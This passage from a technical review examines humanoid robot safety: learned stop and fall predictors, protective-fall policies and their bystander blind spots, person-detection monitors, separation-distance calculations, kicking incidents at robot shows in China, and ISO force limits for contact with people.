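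A more cautious setting recognised 99.4% of the unstoppable states in a separate simulated test, but raised a false alarm in 38% of the stoppable ones. In five recorded runs of the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states and raised a false alarm in 30% of the stoppable ones. The network rated the risk highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, so a cautious monitor would mostly interrupt those tasks.

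The prediction was also sensitive to floor friction. When the simulated friction ranged higher than in training, the network recognised 74.7% of unstoppable states, down from 88.8%. Good grip helps a robot walk but can make a sudden stop more dangerous, because the foot stops abruptly and the body's momentum tips the robot over the edge of the foot.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unsafe states satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2 (SIL 2), a grade on a related scale that corresponds to PLd. This does not follow, because the scale accepts one failure in a hundred uses only for functions needed at most once a year. A monitor that checks the robot continuously has to meet the hourly failure rate, and its accuracy on simulated states does not account for hardware faults or programming errors. Three of the researchers also contributed to the later Siemens paper, in which Ding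 and colleagues write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

### Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Its sensors detect people, and it responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. It also signals its movements with lights and sounds. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

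A robot that sits or kneels has more points of contact with the floor and a lower centre of mass than one standing still, so it may be able to hold the posture without power. If it can, the PLC can cut the power without causing a fall, which completes a Category 1 stop. The robot depends on its balance software only for the few seconds it takes to get down.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive described another option, in which the robot recognises a person and then powers off parts of itself. If it cuts power to its arms while its legs keep balancing, the arms can no longer strike with motor force, but they may drop what they are holding. Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kg. If it holds that load 0.4 m in front of its own centre of mass and leans back to compensate, suddenly losing the load leaves its centre of mass 6 cm behind where it should be. The legs then have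 to correct for this while a person is close by.

凤凰网 reports that the robot also has an independent safety controller that responds in stages when someone enters a danger zone. Agility's public descriptions don't make clear whether this controller can balance the robot itself or only instructs the main balance controller to stop, and the difference is important. A second controller that only stopped the robot and sat it down would remove much of the dependence described above.

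Digit 5 probably has enough computing power for the second controller. It uses IGX Thor, an industrial computer module that, according to NVIDIA, contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply, clock and connections. This processor can execute up to about 12 billion simple instructions per second. Digit's existing balance network has under a million parameters, so running it 100 times a second would take fewer than 100 million multiplications per second. It would be harder to show that the motion sensors and leg motors are reliable enough, and to measure how often the robot falls under the second controller.

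Customers cannot yet buy Digit 5. Agility plans early access for the first half of 2027 and general sales from the end of that year. In November 2025, its chief executive was aiming for full commercial availability earlier, in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Digit's person detection uses NVIDIA's Halos safety platform. NVIDIA opened the platform's base software, Halos Core, to registered developers in early access in June 2026, and described certification of Digit's safety software by an outside body as a later step (NVIDIA, 2026). The public evidence for Digit 5's safety so far consists of descriptions and a video, with no published rates for missed people or failed stops.

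### A neural network that detects people

A conventional laser scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet, so it would keep stopping a robot that has to walk up to shelves. A detector that recognises people would let the robot approach shelves and stop only for workers. But such a detector uses a neural network, and engineers cannot calculate from component lifetimes how often it will fail to detect someone.

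IGX Thor addresses one part of the problem, ordinary hardware reliability. In NVIDIA's published design for external cameras, the large main processor runs the detection network, while the isolated safety island determines whether to order a stop. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, which corresponds to Performance Level e. This rating concerns the island's electronics and development process. Even when the hardware works correctly, the network can fail to recognise a person crouching behind a box.

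The detector must be very accurate. Suppose people approach the robot ten times an hour, and the detector completely misses one approach in 10,000. That makes 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, a thousand times the upper limit for PLd. To stay within the limit, the detector could miss at most one approach in ten million.

Consecutive images are almost identical, so a network that fails to recognise a worker in an unusual posture or a reflective coat is likely to fail in the next image too. Checking many images therefore helps less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a detector that missed a person in 1% of images would miss the person in three consecutive images only one time in a million. Using different kinds of sensor is more useful, since a coat that confuses a camera may still show up clearly in a depth measurement.

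Agility Robotics sets out two principles for using AI in protective functions. Developers should measure the detector's performance, identify the causes of its errors and state the remaining risk. They should also keep checking the detector after deployment, because site conditions can change unexpectedly. If a warehouse introduces new work clothes, a miss rate measured before deployment may no longer apply.

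#### Flagging unfamiliar images

A monitor can check whether the detector is working under conditions that its training covered. One common method uses the list of numbers z that a network computes internally for each image. From the training images, engineers calculate the average μ of these lists and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. For each new image, the monitor then calculates

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

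and raises an alarm if D is too large. An image from a hall filled with steam, for example, may lie far from anything in the training data.

If 1% of normal images exceed the alarm threshold and the camera delivers 30 images a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, but each extra image delays the reaction. The monitor can also miss errors, because the network can overlook a person in an image that looks ordinary.

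NVIDIA describes a similar monitor for its external-camera system but doesn't specify the calculation. The monitor checks for unfamiliar images, blocked cameras and lost connections. In one example, the system switches off an autonomous forklift's own protective sensors while the forklift loads a trailer and no workers are in the area, so that the trailer walls don't trigger constant stops. The system switches the sensors back on when someone enters the area or the monitor raises an alarm.

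The forklift can fall back on a simpler protective system. Digit may have no equivalent, so it may have to stop or sit each time its onboard detector becomes unreliable, and frequent alarms would make it useless for work. Switching off onboard protection also creates a new risk, because an error by the external cameras can then leave the forklift with no person detection. Agility is adding an outside system too. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and on sensing that extends beyond the robot's own sensors.

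### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop works only if it finishes before the person arrives. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance for a fixed machine as

$$S=K\,T+C$$

where K is the person's speed, set at 1.6 m/s for walking, and T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe. C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor responds. For a light curtain that detects objects of 30 mm or more, it is 128 mm.

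A humanoid can also walk towards the person, and it can fall on them. Both add to the distance:

$$S=K\,T+v\left(t_r+\tfrac{t_b}{2}\right)+C+R$$

Here v is the robot's speed, t_r is the time before it begins to brake, t_b is its braking time, and R is the reach of a fall. The factor of one half comes from assuming that the robot slows down at a constant rate.

Ding and colleagues measured or specified how long each step in stopping their G1 takes. At worst, the light curtain took 11 ms, the PLC and its input 50 ms, the wireless message 39 ms and its reception on the robot 20 ms, for a total of 0.12 s. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop, so the worst case is about 1.1 s. If a message is lost, the robot may detect this only after 192 ms, which replaces the 39 ms and raises the total to almost 1.3 s.

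For a rough estimate, suppose a robot as tall as Digit 5 is moving at 1.5 m/s, the top speed reported for an early Digit in New Equipment Digest's *Digit*. Suppose it can stop as fast as the much smaller G1 and then takes another two seconds to sit down. If it falls rigidly, pivoting at its feet, its head lands about 1.8 m from them. The table leaves out C, which for a camera would depend on how accurately the camera measures distance.

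| | Quick halt | Halt, then sit |
|---|---|---|
| Total time T | 1.12 s | 3.12 s |
| Distance the person walks | 1.8 m | 5.0 m |
| Distance the robot travels | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Separation without a fall | 2.7 m | 5.9 m |
| Separation with the reach of a fall | 4.5 m | 7.7 m |

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance, so the stopping time matters more than the robot's speed. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s reduces the distance by only 0.6 m, unless it also reduces the stopping time. Each second the robot takes to sit adds 1.6 m.

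The quick halt needs less space but leaves the robot standing, so a person who keeps walking soon comes within reach of a fall and stays at risk while they remain there. Sitting down needs more warning but largely removes this hazard. A robot could combine the two by halting first and sitting down only if the person keeps coming. The last row is not a strict upper limit, because Digit 5 can work at heights of up to 2.2 m, and if it falls with raised arms its hands may land further away than its head.

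At a blind corner, the robot may not detect a person early enough to sit down in time. If someone appears 2 m from a robot that is standing still and walks towards it, they come within the 1.8 m reach of a fall after 0.12 s and get to the robot after 1.25 s, before it has finished sitting down. To finish before the person comes within reach, the robot would have to start sitting when they are about 5.2 m away. It would need a camera with a view round the corner, or a route that avoids the corner.

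## Predicting falls and falling with less damage

A controlled stop works only while the balance controller works and the robot can still recover. A hard push, a dead motor or an empty battery can make a fall unavoidable. Engineers can try to design the robot to detect such a fall early and change how it lands.

### How much energy a fall releases

The 70 kg robot from the earlier examples has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. If it falls, gravity releases about

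$$mgh = 70\times 9.81\times 0.9 \approx 600\ \text{J}$$

which is as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 6 m. The head lands fastest. If a robot 1.7 m tall tips over like a rigid rod, its potential energy turns into rotation about the feet:

$$mg\frac{L}{2}=\frac12\left(\frac13 mL^2\right)\omega^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{top}}=\omega L=\sqrt{3gL}\approx 7\ \text{m/s}$$

Here ω is the speed of rotation and L is the robot's height. When the top of the rod has fallen to 1.2 m, about the height of a seated person's head, it is moving at 3.8 m/s.

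The calculation assumes that the robot starts at rest, its mass is evenly spread, its joints stay locked and its feet do not slide. If the knees buckle, the head is usually moving more slowly when the robot lands. A robot walking at 1 m/s has another 35 J of kinetic energy. The centre of mass also stops slightly above the floor because the body has thickness.

The force of the landing depends on the distance over which the robot stops. If a single contact absorbed all 600 J within 2 cm, the average force would be 30,000 N. Over 20 cm, it would be 3,000 N. A robot can therefore soften a fall by letting its joints give way, sharing the load between several contacts, and braking with its motors on the way down, but it has little time to do so. *Direction-changing fall control of humanoid robots* (Goswami, Yun and colleagues, 2014) gives the duration of a full-sized humanoid's fall after a mild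 push as 0.8 to 0.9 s, and many falls are faster.

### How SafeFall detects a fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two neural networks. A predictor monitors the robot continuously, and a protective policy takes control of the joints only when the predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable.

The predictor is a recurrent network, so it keeps information from earlier readings and can tell a brief wobble from a growing tilt. It uses only the pelvis's tilt, the body's turning speed, and the joint angles and speeds. Each prediction takes less than 0.5 ms.

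For training, the researchers disturbed a simulated Unitree G1 robot 81,920 times as it walked, using pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays and altered physical properties, often in combination. Nobody can mark the exact moment when a stumble becomes a fall, so they labelled the first two thirds of each run as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling, and excluded the ambiguous part in between from training.

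When the researchers labelled the last 0.2 s as falling, the predictor warned of falls an average of 0.41 s ahead and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. When they labelled the ambiguous part as safe instead, the false-alarm rate rose to 0.35% and the warning shortened to 0.18 s.

The predictor makes 50 judgements a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if its errors were independent. Ordinary walking should cause fewer, because the test runs were deliberately disturbed and errors tend to come in clusters. Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they gave the real robot gentle pushes it could recover from. Neither result shows how many times a month a working robot would drop to the floor unnecessarily.

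The labels also do not prove that a fall was unavoidable, since some other sequence of steps might have prevented it. The network learns what the moments before impact look like under one walking controller. When the researchers switched to a controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor, although the protective policy still worked. An update to a robot's balance software may therefore require retraining the predictor.

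### What SafeFall protects

The protective policy learns by reinforcement learning in episodes of 40 control steps, or 0.8 s, so that the brief impact is not lost in a long stretch of uneventful motion. Training starts from random poses just above the ground and moves on to states that the predictor has classified as falling. The main penalty is for contact forces:

$$P=\frac1N\sum_i w_i\,[f_i-m_ig]_+ \;+\; 0.3\,\max_i\, w_i\,[f_i-m_ig]_+$$

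Here f_i is the force on body part i, m_i g is that part's weight, and N is the number of parts in contact. The brackets turn negative values into zero. The factor w_i is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shanks and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. If only one part touches the floor, the penalty for a force 1 N above the part's weight on the head is twice the penalty for a force 1,000 N above it on the torso. Further penalties apply to loads on the joints and to torques above the motors' ratings.

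Meng and colleagues compared the policy with three simpler reactions in over 5,000 simulated falls at speeds of up to 4 m/s.

| Reaction | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold an upright pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the joints yield against damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
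| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The reported 68% reduction in contact force is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which needs no training, the reduction is 59%. With SafeFall, the contact force had a standard deviation of about 1,000 N, so some falls were much harder than average.

On a real G1, the researchers tested pushes, a misstep off a 30 cm platform and a trip while running at 3 m/s. The robot braced itself with its elbows and flipped its hands up out of the way. The peak impulse over 100 ms was 286 newton-seconds, 22% less than with damping. Impulse decreases less than peak force because even a soft landing must remove the robot's momentum. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

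### Two designs without a separate predictor

In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) let a simulated G1 learn its own way of falling. It learned to bend its arms into a triangle that holds the trunk off the floor, and to spread its legs, which lowers the body and resists rolling. An earlier reward that directly encouraged bracing had led the robot to ram its straight arms into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints.

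The researchers tested 162 combinations of push, walking speed and motor failure, with about 100 runs of each. With their falling policy, the robot had lower contact forces and less kinetic energy in its body parts than when it went limp, held a default pose or continued with the normal controller. Holding the default pose caused the least impact of joints against their end stops. The normal controller produced higher contact forces than the default pose, so continuing to try to balance can make a landing worse. In the test on a real robot, a researcher pushed it and the team switched to the falling policy at the same moment. The published design gives the robot no way to detect the fall itself.

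*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes FIRM, a system that uses a single policy to prevent falls, soften them and stand up again, so it doesn't have to switch between policies. Training started with five recordings of people falling and getting up, and reinforcement learning generated many variations of them.

All five recordings contained a complete fall, so a policy trained only on them would have treated every wobble as a fall. The researchers therefore joined the beginnings of falls to later moments when the person was getting up and the pelvis was at a similar height. This taught the policy to return to standing without always going to the ground first. In one demonstration, a real G1 regained its balance after its motors had produced no torque for half a second.

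FIRM's results are better for getting up than for landing softly. In simulation, it stood up in 96% of trials on flat ground, 93% on uneven ground and 56% on wavy ground. A policy trained only to stand up achieved 99%, 23% and 10%. The real robot got up in all ten trials on a mat and eight of ten on a slippery surface, while the manufacturer's routine succeeded in ten and seven. FIRM reduced impacts compared with going limp, but its peak internal joint force of 41.2 N was only slightly below the 42.4 N of a policy that closely followed the human recordings. The spread between trials was more than ten times the difference between the two policies.

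FIRM uses only measurements of the robot's own body. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a depth camera so that the robot could place its arms on stairs or uneven ground. In simulated falls on varied terrain, the new policy got the robot back on its feet in 91% of trials, compared with 81% for a version without the camera and 22% for FIRM.

### When to give up on balance

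Labelling a longer period before impact as falling can make SafeFall's warning come earlier. The last column below gives the robot's lean when the warning comes, assuming a 1.3 m tall G1 topples from rest like a rigid rod.

| Period labelled as falling | Stable states misclassified | Average warning | Calculated lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s | 35° |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s | 24° |
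| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s | 9° |
| Last third of the run, with nothing left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s | 2° |

When the robot is leaning by only 2° or 9°, a step might still save it, so a protective policy that takes over then may cause a needless fall. At 35°, the robot has less than 0.3 s left, about as long as one step takes in the earlier examples. Azulay and colleagues waited until the robot was leaning by 20° in their tests on a real G1, which leaves about 0.46 s in the rod model.

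The best moment to switch depends on how much the protective fall helps. Suppose the balance controller will fail with probability p, an unprotected fall does damage D_hard, and a protected one does D_soft. Switching leads to D_soft for certain, while continuing leads to an average of p × D_hard. Switching is therefore better when

$$p>\frac{D_{\text{soft}}}{D_{\text{hard}}}$$

If damage is proportional to SafeFall's peak contact forces, the threshold is 1,279/4,036, or about a third. A robot designed only to protect its own hardware should then drop to the floor even when it has a good chance of staying up. This rule ignores the option of waiting for another reading, but it shows why the threshold should change when someone is close. If both kinds of fall would injure that person equally, the ratio is 1, and the robot should keep trying to balance until the fall is certain.

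### Whom the fall protects

None of these four systems includes a bystander in its reward. Meng and colleagues weight each part of the robot by how expensive and important it is. Shi and colleagues penalise contact forces on the robot's body, as do the two policies that also get the robot back on its feet. Azulay and colleagues' robot uses a camera to sense the shape of the terrain, but it was trained on slopes, steps and rough ground without people. Shi and colleagues leave awareness of nearby objects to future work.

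Adding people to the simulation without changing the reward could train the policy to fall on them. A human body is softer than a floor, so landing on someone would reduce the contact forces and increase the reward.

A landing that does less damage to the robot can also reach further across the floor. If the weight of the body parts is ignored, SafeFall's formula gives a penalty of 1,300 points for a force of 2,000 N on the torso alone, but only 433 if the torso and both elbows share that force equally. Training therefore favours putting more of the body on the ground, which often means throwing the arms or legs outwards.

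If a robot with shoulders 0.45 m wide falls straight forward with its arms at its sides, it covers about 0.23 m on either side of its centre line. If it extends each elbow or hand another 0.4 m outward, it covers 0.63 m on either side, enough to hit someone standing half a metre to the side. Shi and colleagues measured a related shift in kinetic energy. Their policy reduced it in the head, torso and pelvis but increased it in the shoulders and elbows, the parts most likely to reach a person beside the robot.

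The robot may also change the direction of its fall to limit damage to itself. Xu and colleagues show a G1 redirecting a fall sideways so that its arm can cushion the landing, which could take it towards someone beside it. Rolling also softens the impact, but carries the robot further across the floor.

Some protective movements help both. SafeFall often pulls in the robot's legs so that the pelvis sinks first, which shortens the robot's reach and lowers the height from which its head falls. A planned stop that ends in sitting does the same.

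### Steering a fall away from people

Researchers studied the danger that falling robots pose to bystanders before current learned policies existed. Lee and Goswami (2013) state that a falling robot should first avoid hitting nearby people or objects, and that it should minimise damage to itself when it falls in an open space. The patent application *Intelligent Stepping For Humanoid Fall Direction Change* gives a cat and a human child as examples of what the robot should avoid.

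Goswami and colleagues developed this into a working controller. A robot normally topples over an edge of its support polygon, so moving that edge changes the direction of the fall. The controller first finds the gaps between nearby objects. If the robot is already falling into a gap, it locks its joints and lets the fall continue. Otherwise it compares the fall directions it could produce by lifting a leg or stepping to different places. It can also swing the arms and trunk to turn the body towards a gap.

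In one simulation, the researchers pushed a 54 kg robot towards an object 1.2 m in front of it. Without the controller, the robot fell on the object. A well-chosen step turned the direction of the fall 100° away from the object. Adding body movement to the step turned it 180°, so the robot fell backwards.

They then tested the method on a NAO robot, which is 57 cm tall and weighs 5.2 kg. Dolls occupied three of the four sectors in front of it, and a machine pushed it from behind. In four trials with different arrangements of the dolls, the robot fell into the empty sector each time, but its motors sometimes stalled under load, which the researchers report made it hard to get consistent results.

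The controller needs to know where every object is and assumes that the objects stay still. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.4 m during a fall of 0.85 s and could walk into the gap the robot is falling towards. Most of the tests also began with the robot standing still. Goswami and colleagues expected a larger robot to do better because it takes longer to fall, but they did not test one.

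A designer could combine SafeFall's penalties with a safety condition like that of the FAITH filter described earlier, which also made a simulated robot fall away from a person. However, the robot would have only a few tenths of a second both to limit damage and to direct its fall away from the person. A step to change direction may take 0.3 s, which is most of SafeFall's average warning time.

### Falls without power

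Steering a fall and bracing for it both need working motors. Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, compared passive falls in simulation and found that a robot with stiffly held joints falls as a single rigid body in its initial direction, while a robot with limp joints moves in a more complex way that is harder to predict. Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails would therefore make the direction of the fall more predictable, but they would also stop the legs from folding, so the robot would keep its full reach.

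Padding reduces damage even when a fall isn't predicted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m, a 12 mm layer reduced the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kN. The padded robot survived more than 30 consecutive falls, while the unpadded robot broke after one or two dynamic falls.

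Wang and colleagues also measured the peak pressure the robot exerted on what it hit. Padding reduced this from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa on the floor when they pushed the robot over, and from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa on a sandbag struck by its arm. These results support the claim that padding can protect bystanders as well as the robot, although a sandbag test cannot establish whether a person would be injured. Padding does not reduce the robot's weight, so if the 42 kg robot comes to rest entirely on someone, it still presses down with about 410 N until it gets up or somebody lifts it off.

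## How a robot that keeps its balance can still hurt someone

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The boy crouched in pain but was not seriously injured. The accounts describe a spinning kick like those in the show, not a stumble or a fall, so the robot's balance control had not failed.

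### The kick in Urumqi and others like it

A robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth at a site with no solid barrier, where many children were watching from close by, according to the news magazine 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and lists the exact cause of the kick as not established.

Reports differ on who or what controlled the robot. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, writes that it was running a programmed routine, but names no source. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, relays the parents' complaint that staff were operating it. Both accounts can be true. A manager at another park told 中国新闻周刊 that people run such robots with a handheld remote control. A Global Times report on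 a different Unitree show, reposted in the forum thread *2026 Year of the Horse*, quotes staff as saying that the robots followed preset instructions and corrected their own posture. In Urumqi, an operator may therefore have started a stored kick by remote control while the robot's own software kept it upright, but no source confirms this.

In March 2026, a boy climbed over a safety cordon at a shopping mall in Linyi, and the leg of a performing humanoid hit him. An employee of the rental company said that the robot could not break off a move in time once it had received the command, according to the business news outlet 第一财经's *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (2026). If so, the operator could choose when a kick began but perhaps not stop it. Even if the robot can stop, a child running at 2 m/s covers the last metre to it in half a second, so the operator has little time to react.

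An earlier case is better documented. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. Her mother, who had watched the surveillance footage, said in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部* (2026) that the robot approached under staff control, took two steps forward and spun round with its leg raised while the girl stood still. The museum said the operator had misjudged the distance. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company running the shows had settled with the family. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", but the mother's and the museum's accounts both suggest that the operator let the robot get too close.

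Similar accidents have happened with other kinds of motion. A dancing robot in a Shaanxi mall hit a child in the face with its arm and carried on with its routine, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). A G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Both robots carried out their motions even though someone was in the way. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed by 第一财经, said that many shows do not reduce the robot's torque or range of motion, because this would spoil the effect.

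### Dangerous movements that nobody planned

Balance control alone can also make a robot hit someone. Futurism describes another show in China where a G1 lost its balance, fell and thrashed its limbs, hitting a man in the nose. The report gives no cause, but a controller that keeps sending balancing commands after the robot has fallen could produce such movements.

None of the constraints in the quadratic programs described earlier refers to a person. If the fastest way to regain balance swings a hand into someone's head, no constraint prevents it. The controller treats the contact only as an unexplained tracking error and pushes harder to correct it.

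The arms have to move fast to be of any use. Suppose the 70 kg robot from the earlier examples swings both arms to stop itself from tipping over. A turning moment of 30 N·m has the same effect on its balance as moving the centre of pressure further out by

$$\frac{30}{70\times 9.81}\approx 0.044\ \text{m}$$

This is a useful gain for a robot whose toes reach only 0.15 m ahead of its centre of mass. If each arm is a uniform rod 0.6 m long and weighing 4 kg, the pair has a moment of inertia of 0.96 kg·m² about the shoulders. After 0.2 s, the arms turn at 30 × 0.2/0.96 = 6.3 rad/s and the hands move at about 3.8 m/s.

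A recovery step is also fast. To cover 0.6 m in 0.3 s, the foot must average 2 m/s, and it peaks at about 3 m/s if it speeds up and slows down smoothly. A slower step would hit a bystander's shin less hard, but the robot would recover from fewer pushes.

Learned controllers also don't account for people unless their training includes them. A collision-avoidance filter can add a constraint against hitting people, but only those the sensors have detected, and it may conflict with the step the robot needs to keep its balance.

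### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against the robot maker Figure centres on how hard a humanoid can hit. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He accuses Figure of dismissing several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

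In Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", and that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that, according to the lawsuit, the Figure 02 model exerted more force in tests than such a fracture requires. The lawsuit also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. According to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, Figure denies the claims, says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and has promised to fight the case in court.

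These reports date from November 2025, before any court had examined either account, and they don't show where the case stands now. The alleged test forces would be the most useful evidence, because engineers could compare them directly with limits for the human body. The gash is harder to interpret. A hard edge can cut sheet metal with moderate force if the contact area is small enough, but the same force spread over a padded forearm might only bruise someone.

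### Force and pressure limits

Such limits exist for industrial robots that work next to people. ISO published them in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and the standard ISO 10218-2:2025 now covers their subject matter. The limits are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain, well short of injury. The pressure limits are based on tests in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt.

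The 2016 document has separate limits for sustained contact, in which the robot traps part of the body, and brief contact, in which the person can recoil.

| Body part | Sustained force | Sustained pressure | Brief force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Chest, at the breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No brief contact permitted |

A tester checks a robot by letting it run into a measuring device while it performs its actual task. The device contains a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body part it represents: 10 N/mm for the abdomen and 25 N/mm for the chest. A soft cover represents skin and flesh, and a pressure-sensitive film records the pressure across the contact area. The tester needs both readings because a fingertip can exceed the pressure limit with a force that would be harmless from a flat palm.

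The specification also provides a simple model for estimating the peak force F of a brief collision:

$$F=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \frac1\mu=\frac1{m_H}+\frac1{m_R}$$

Here v is the speed of the impact, k the stiffness of the body part, m_H the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. For the abdomen, m_H is 40 kg. If the foot and shank of a robot recovering its balance act as a 3 kg mass and hit a kneeling person in the abdomen at 3 m/s, the peak force is about 500 N, more than twice the limit. The foot would have to slow to 1.3 m/s to stay within the limit.

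A swinging arm, modelled as a uniform 4 kg rod that pivots at the shoulder, acts at its tip like a mass of about 1.3 kg. At 3.8 m/s, it hits the chest with a peak force of about 680 N, more than twice the 280 N limit. An arm swing that adds four centimetres to the robot's balance margin can therefore also exceed the force limit.

### Why the limits are hard to apply to a humanoid

For a bolted arm that repeats one program, a tester can find the few places where it could hit or trap someone. A humanoid can touch people with any part of its surface. Pairing just 20 places on the robot with the 29 points on the human body gives 580 combinations, each of which would need testing in many postures and at many speeds. A learned policy may also produce a movement the tester has never seen.

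The robot's effective mass, m_R, also changes. In the specification's simple model, it is half the mass of the moving parts, plus the load. That is a kilogram or two when only a forearm moves, but 35 kg when the whole 70 kg robot walks into someone, which lowers the permitted speed for contact with the abdomen to 0.5 m/s. Effective mass also depends on posture, because a bent elbow folds on impact, while a straight arm that hits someone end-on has much of the trunk's mass behind it.

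Stopping does not necessarily end the contact, because a humanoid can come to rest by leaning on the person. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 0.15 m beyond its toes and a person is holding it up at a height of 0.9 m. Balancing the moments about the toes gives

$$F=\frac{70\times9.81\times0.15}{0.9}\approx 114\ \text{N}$$

This force exceeds the limit for sustained force on the abdomen, even if the arms don't push. A bolted-down robot arm can release a trapped person by relaxing its motors or backing away. If the humanoid relaxes its motors, it collapses on the person, and it must recover its balance before it can back away.

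A fall exceeds the limits by far more. In the model, the 220 N limit for the abdomen corresponds to an impact energy of

$$E=\frac{F^2}{2k}=\frac{220^2}{2\times10{,}000}\approx 2.4\ \text{J}$$

while the falling robot releases about 600 J. Padding narrows this gap only in part. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, a padded robot arm struck a sandbag with a peak pressure of 8.0 MPa. The brief limit for the abdomen is twice the sustained one, or 2.8 MPa. The comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a soft cover alone may not be enough for a fast arm.

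The limits do not cover children. The volunteers were adults, and the standard is intended for workplaces. A robot hand that works at an adult's waist height is level with a small child's face, where the specification does not permit even light, brief contact.

### Joints that yield on contact

Engineers can reduce contact forces by letting the joints give way. The most common form of compliant control, impedance control, applies the joint controllers' spring-and-damper law to the hand as a whole. If a person blocks the hand 0.3 m short of its target, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m produces a steady push of 300 N. At 200 N/m, the push is 60 N, just below the sustained limit for the face.

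The same softness makes the arm worse at holding a load in position. A 5 kg box pulls the hand down by 5 cm at the higher stiffness and by almost 25 cm at the lower one. The controller can add an upward force equal to the box's weight, but only if it has a value for that weight. If someone then takes the box away, the extra 49 N pushes the empty hand upwards until the software detects the change.

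Capping the motor torque has a similar drawback. With a limit of 30 N·m at the shoulder, an arm 0.6 m long can press sideways with at most 50 N. Holding the 4 kg arm straight out takes 12 N·m, which leaves enough torque to lift only about 3 kg. A robot that moves heavy containers needs several times the 30 N·m limit, and software that raises the cap for lifting has to lower it before the arm touches a person.

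Neither measure does much to reduce the peak force at the start of a blow. In the collision model, the force of the swinging arm on the chest peaks about 11 ms after contact. A policy that runs at 50 Hz issues a command only every 20 ms, so the peak may be over before its next command. The joint controllers react faster, but they cannot remove the momentum the arm already has. Only a lower speed, a lighter arm or a softer surface reduces this peak much.

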